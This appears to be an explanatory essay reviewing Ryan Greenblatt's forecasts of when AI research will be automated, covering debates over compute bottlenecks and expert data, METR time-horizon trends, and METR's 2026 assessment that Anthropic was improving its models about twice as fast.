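The post gives an example with 200 activities that each take up at least 0.1% of the work. Suppose AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but is of little help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster, however good the AI is at everything else.

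Greenblatt answered in the comments that the scenario's definitions rule this case out. AI that outperforms the best researchers must be at least competitive with them at every activity that could hold up the work, and it runs 30 times faster. Even if it were only as good as a person at the last ten activities, it would finish them in a thirtieth of the time, which raises the ceiling from 100 to 3,000. The author agreed that the objection rested mainly on a misreading of the milestones. The objection still applies to the period before full automation, when AI will be bad at some of the work.

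Greenblatt concluded that for full automation, the objection has to be about computing power, since thinking faster does not make an experiment on a fixed set of chips finish sooner. He answered that researchers could choose better experiments. He guessed that the best employee of an AI company uses computing power ten times as effectively as the median one. An AI ahead of the best employee by twice that gap would use it 100 times as effectively as that employee. Extending the gap beyond the human range is also a guess. Greenblatt himself thought the multipliers in *AI 2027* were too high.

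### Testing the slow-corporations argument

Greenblatt and Lifland compare three hypothetical AI companies. NormalCorp is a future company with 4,000 researchers, ten million H100 chips and a year to work. SlowCorp has the same total computing power but only one week and 800 researchers, none better than NormalCorp's median researcher. AutomatedCorp has 50 years and 200,000 researchers, all of them world-class. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. If AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is about as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

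The two steps are equal if labour and computing power combine as in Greenblatt's formula. SlowCorp has 50 times less time than NormalCorp, and its smaller staff counts as a further factor of about 3 after a discount for parallel work. The square root of 150 is about 12, close to his guess of ten. The step up to AutomatedCorp gives nearly the same figure before counting its better researchers. But if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 0.5, SlowCorp would be almost 80 times slower than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp would be less than twice as fast as NormalCorp.

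Greenblatt and Lifland list several such asymmetries. They cut SlowCorp's workforce only fivefold but multiply AutomatedCorp's by 50, to account for the diminishing value of extra staff. They concede that a week is an unusually awkward amount of time for people to work with, and suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks. Losing the best researchers may also hurt more than gaining extra ones helps, but they do not adjust their numbers for this.

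A harder problem is that real companies choose how to balance spending on staff and chips, so a large cut in either could slow research much more than a large increase would speed it up. Similarly, a farmer with the right balance of land and water would lose most of the wheat with a hundredth of the water but gain little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, so research evidently works with widely varying ratios of staff to computing power. Companies also cannot buy staff who think 50 times faster at any price, so they have never been able to balance spending on such staff against spending on chips.

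The reply is good, and the post's numbers strengthen it. AutomatedCorp would have about one H100 for each researcher at work, far less than NormalCorp's 2,500 but still much more computing power than researchers had in 2012. Researchers then made rapid progress, but on much smaller systems, and one H100 per researcher may be too little to learn anything useful about a system trained on millions of them. The argument therefore depends on whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs. Greenblatt suggested to 80,000 Hours that Google could look for occasions when a team had received too much or too little computing power by mistake, and measure how its progress changed. Even that would show only the effect of small changes to today's mix of researchers and computing power.

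### One company among many

A commenter on the 2025 forecast objected that automation would speed up only the part of a company's algorithmic progress that it produces itself. Suppose the first company to automate produces only 30% of its progress and gets the rest from rivals, universities and public code. With a multiplier of 15, its overall algorithmic progress would be 0.3 × 15 + 0.7, or 5.2, times as fast.

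The commenter expected a smaller effect in practice, because a leader would either be far enough ahead to produce most of its own improvements or have rivals that automated at about the same time. Greenblatt agreed that the leading companies produce most algorithmic progress. He was unsure how much the leader gains from its closest rivals, and accepted that this could make progress substantially slower unless the leader acquired their chips.

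### Does AI need more data from human experts?

Patel's main doubt in the 2026 interview was about data. Since GPT-3, AI companies have paid experts in programming, law and other fields to produce worked examples and practice tasks, an industry Patel said was worth tens of billions of dollars. Patel thought this expertise explained much of AI's improvement, and that automated researchers could not replace it by inventing better algorithms.

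Greenblatt thought that AI research would have lost little without the last two doublings of expert-made data. He thought practice tasks had improved mainly because researchers had learned which ones to build, and because AI now does much of the building. He guessed that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing power as on data. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of the economy, yet the economy would stop without it. That is a fair reply to the spending figures, but an automated company would keep the data it already had. Greenblatt's forecast depends on how much progress would slow if expert data stopped growing, and neither of them had a measurement of that.

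Patel is running an experiment with Jerry Han, a college student, that may help. They are training models with today's best methods on the best data from each year since 2019, and with each year's methods on 2026 data. Greenblatt warned that the results would need careful interpretation. Training text has improved mostly because researchers learned how to filter what was already on the internet, and automated researchers could do that without any new experts.

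The two also disagreed about what an AI could do after five years of such progress. Patel doubted that it could run a chip factory or win over Congress without data from those settings, just as a brilliant graduate would not know how to negotiate a deal with Iran. Greenblatt expected AI to learn on the job, after training on a very wide range of unfamiliar tasks. He said current systems can learn as much about a large body of code in an hour as a person might in a few weeks, though not as much as someone who has worked on it for two years. He also said AI that excelled only at research, including the design of chips, factories and robots, would still transform the world.

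This objection is weaker against the speed of AI research than against the range of jobs AI could then do, because experiments in AI research produce their own data. Greenblatt allowed an exception for the largest experiments, where researchers get only a few tries and an AI would have the least to learn from.

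## When did Greenblatt expect automation, and how have the forecasts fared?

In January 2025, Greenblatt gave about a 20% chance that, by January 2027, an AI company would be using AI that helped its researchers as much as working ten times faster would. He put the chance at 25% if the company had some extra time to adopt the system. He had in mind AI that could do most of a research engineer's job, such as writing experiment code and making it run efficiently.

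A commenter replied that such AI might double the productivity of a company's researchers but could not raise it tenfold. The commenter expected engineers to finish sooner, but a few senior researchers would still have to decide for themselves which ideas deserved a large training run. Greenblatt answered that engineering is most of the labour. He also calculated that running 50 copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a quarter of the time would cost about $400,000 a year, which he thought comparable to salaries.

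He expected full automation to take longer. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that it had a 25% chance of arriving within four years and a 50% chance within eight. Counted from January 2025, those periods end at the start of 2029 and 2033.

### The update after GPT-5

In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt cut his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

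His main evidence was METR's time horizon, the length, in human working time, of tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record. But at the start of 2025 he had thought much faster progress than this quite plausible, with horizons perhaps reaching eight hours by August. He also suspected that most of the gain came in a single jump when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3. The later date moved less because steady progress also suggested that current methods were not about to stall.

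Greenblatt then expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for two years. At that pace, AI would complete two-week tasks 50% of the time by about the start of 2028, and one-month tasks 80% of the time in about four years. He expected automation to speed up AI research substantially only after that, and his median estimate for the time from there to fully automated research engineering was about two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought the doublings might speed up much sooner. He gave about a 35% chance that they would come twice as fast on average before AI reached one-month tasks, while Greenblatt gave 10% or 15%.

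Greenblatt's forecast of a doubling every 170 days soon looked too slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised estimates for 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. Greenblatt's pace would give a little over fourfold. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, so his forecast for the two-year average could still prove more accurate than the first months suggest.

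### The reply to Anthropic

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt replied late that year in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, giving the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic had not said exactly what such a system could do, so he proposed that it should at least be able to automate AI research almost completely. Under his proposal, the prediction would clearly have failed if no AI could do this by the start of July 2027.

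To work out what would have to happen first, Greenblatt shortened the timeline in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length and worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. On that schedule, research engineers would work as if they were 1.8 times faster in March 2026, almost three times faster in June and five times faster in September. By December, AI would do all of their work.

Greenblatt himself expected a speedup of 1.75 times by the end of 2026 and about 2 times by early 2027. METR's long-running trend implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour tasks with 50% reliability, but only 3-hour tasks with 80% reliability. He guessed that in real work inside an AI company, AI could handle tasks only half as long as it could in METR's tests. He also did not think faster engineering would close the gap quickly, because engineers working ten times faster might make overall AI progress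 only 70% faster.

Greenblatt wrote down in advance what would change his forecast. If by June 2026 engineers were working about three times faster and AI was usually finishing multi-week tasks inside AI companies, he would give full automation before May 2027 a probability of perhaps 20% and move his median to around mid-2029.

### The reversal of spring 2026

He changed his mind before June, mostly in February. His probability of full automation by the end of 2028 rose from around 15% to a bit below 30%. That headline number doesn't distinguish between two milestones, which Redwood Research separates in a footnote. The 30% is for "parity", the point at which a company would do better to dismiss all its AI research staff than to go back to the AI of 2020. For full automation, a stricter standard, he gave perhaps 26%. This put him almost exactly where he had been in January 2025.

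New models from Anthropic and OpenAI had beaten his expectations twice in a row, and he expected companies to train with much more computing power in 2026. He also said he had underestimated time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. He had expected them to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now seemed about 20 times as long, and he thought more than 100 times was plausible.

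On such tasks an AI system can write its own tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project. Once the system can notice and repair most of its mistakes, a task twice as long is not much harder, so each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Greenblatt had missed that easy checking helps in two ways, because the company can train its AI on these tasks and the AI can keep checking its own work while doing them.

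Greenblatt tried AI on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. The AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of that work, though the code was low quality. On a hard AI research task, it made between a few days and a little over a week of progress, because it chose ideas badly and spent most of its time on small adjustments. Greenblatt did not say what the tasks were, so others cannot repeat the trials. The difference between the software and research results helps explain why his forecast rose only to 26%. Most AI research needs expensive experiments or good judgement, and he thought AI was at least several years from matching the best human researchers at using expensive resources.

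His median for parity was early 2031. In August 2026 he still gave a median of about 2030 or 2031.

### How fast were researchers working by mid-2026?

Greenblatt estimated in April 2026 that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were getting work done as if they were 1.6 times faster. That was already close to the 1.75 times he had expected for December.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in the same month, amid reports that its staff had become four times as productive. Greenblatt replied with *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. He wanted Anthropic to define what it was measuring and to say what senior people such as co-founder Jared Kaplan believed the labour acceleration to be. Ideally, he wrote, a third party would survey the staff. Without a better explanation, he thought Anthropic could reasonably leave such surveys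 out of the documents it publishes with new models.

Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In May, METR (2026) reported that respondents put the median gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, but the gain in speed at 3 times. METR expected the speed figure to overstate the gain in value, and gave tentative reasons to suspect that the answers to both questions were too high.

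Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to avoid self-reports. Anthropic had said that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and found that a researcher's output had more than doubled under every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagreed. Much of the argument depends on the assumption about code quality, and Greenblatt's own trials had produced a lot of poor code.

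### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then got the kind of access Greenblatt had asked for. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, training, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

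On 5 November METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. The published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

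That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do. The result also depends on when the change is assumed to have begun. When Anthropic fitted its own trend in April, progress had become 1.9 times faster if the change began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times faster if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6.

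METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

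Outsiders can check little of this. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The redactions include the reasons for the 80%. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not settle the matter.

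Anthropic's earlier statements lend the central estimate some support. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In a companion paper, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

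### Who changed their forecasts?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, called it the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Greenblatt helped with the modelling for Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra finds that doubling the pace of overall progress requires software progress two to three times as fast, which in turn requires labour four to nine times as fast, under the equivalent of Greenblatt's square-root rule. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra arrives at a roughly tenfold speedup in labour, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

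The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, revised its dates within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is 80% of the measured gain. That is five months ahead of their scenario. Kokotajlo had been the most bullish of the group. He gave a 50% chance that, before 2029, AI would be good enough that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. The whole group now thinks such AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

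Patel, who had doubted in August that automated researchers could do without expert data, also changed position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up of reactions to METR's assessment, lists Patel as now expecting superintelligence by 2030. The assessment was one reason, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel attributed much of the change to how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

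Ege Erdil, another researcher, expects a longer wait than Greenblatt. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040, though that may be a broader milestone than Greenblatt's. The two disagree more about the 2030s than about the next two years, because Erdil's 20% is not far below the 26% Greenblatt gave in the spring and is for a milestone that is harder to reach.

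The assessment itself contains good grounds for doubt. AI has improved fastest at well-specified tasks, as Greenblatt found in his own trials, and a company whose models get better at them twice as fast may not be getting twice as good at choosing research directions. The figure of 1.4 would also mean a much smaller change in labour than Cotra's tenfold change.

### Which forecasts can be scored?

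Greenblatt's short-term forecasts from late 2025 were too low. He expected engineers to be 1.75 times faster by the end of 2026, but in April he estimated that they were already almost that much faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that, though the bottom of its range is not.

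The January 2025 forecast of tenfold labour acceleration has a month left, and whether it has already come true depends on how one converts overall progress into labour acceleration. If AI has made overall progress 1.7 to 2 times as fast, and software supplies two fifths of progress, as Greenblatt assumed in late 2024, then algorithmic progress must be about 2.8 to 3.5 times as fast. Under his square-root rule, that requires labour acceleration of roughly 8 to 12 times, which would mean the forecast has come true or nearly has. Under the milder deductions for limited computing power that he used in the same post, it requires labour acceleration of only about 3.4 to 4.8 times. The commenter who allowed for a doubling looks too pessimistic on either calculation, unless the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range.

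The baselines differ too. METR compared Anthropic's pace with the company's pace in 2024 and 2025, when its researchers already had some help from AI. The gain would be somewhat larger if measured from Greenblatt's baseline of January 2023.

It is less clear whether the threefold gain that Greenblatt set as a condition for June 2026 was reached. His April figure of 1.6 is well short of it, and Kwa's analysis puts the gain only at more than twofold. If Cotra's tenfold figure is right and applies to engineers, Anthropic would be ahead of the fivefold gain that Greenblatt listed for September in a schedule he considered very unlikely.

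His 6% forecast for powerful AI stays open until July 2027, and his forecasts of full automation until at least the start of 2029, because no company has yet fully automated its research. Even then, one outcome will be weak evidence of whether 15% or 26% was the better estimate. His spring forecast for easily checked software tasks can be tested much sooner. He expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person years or decades.
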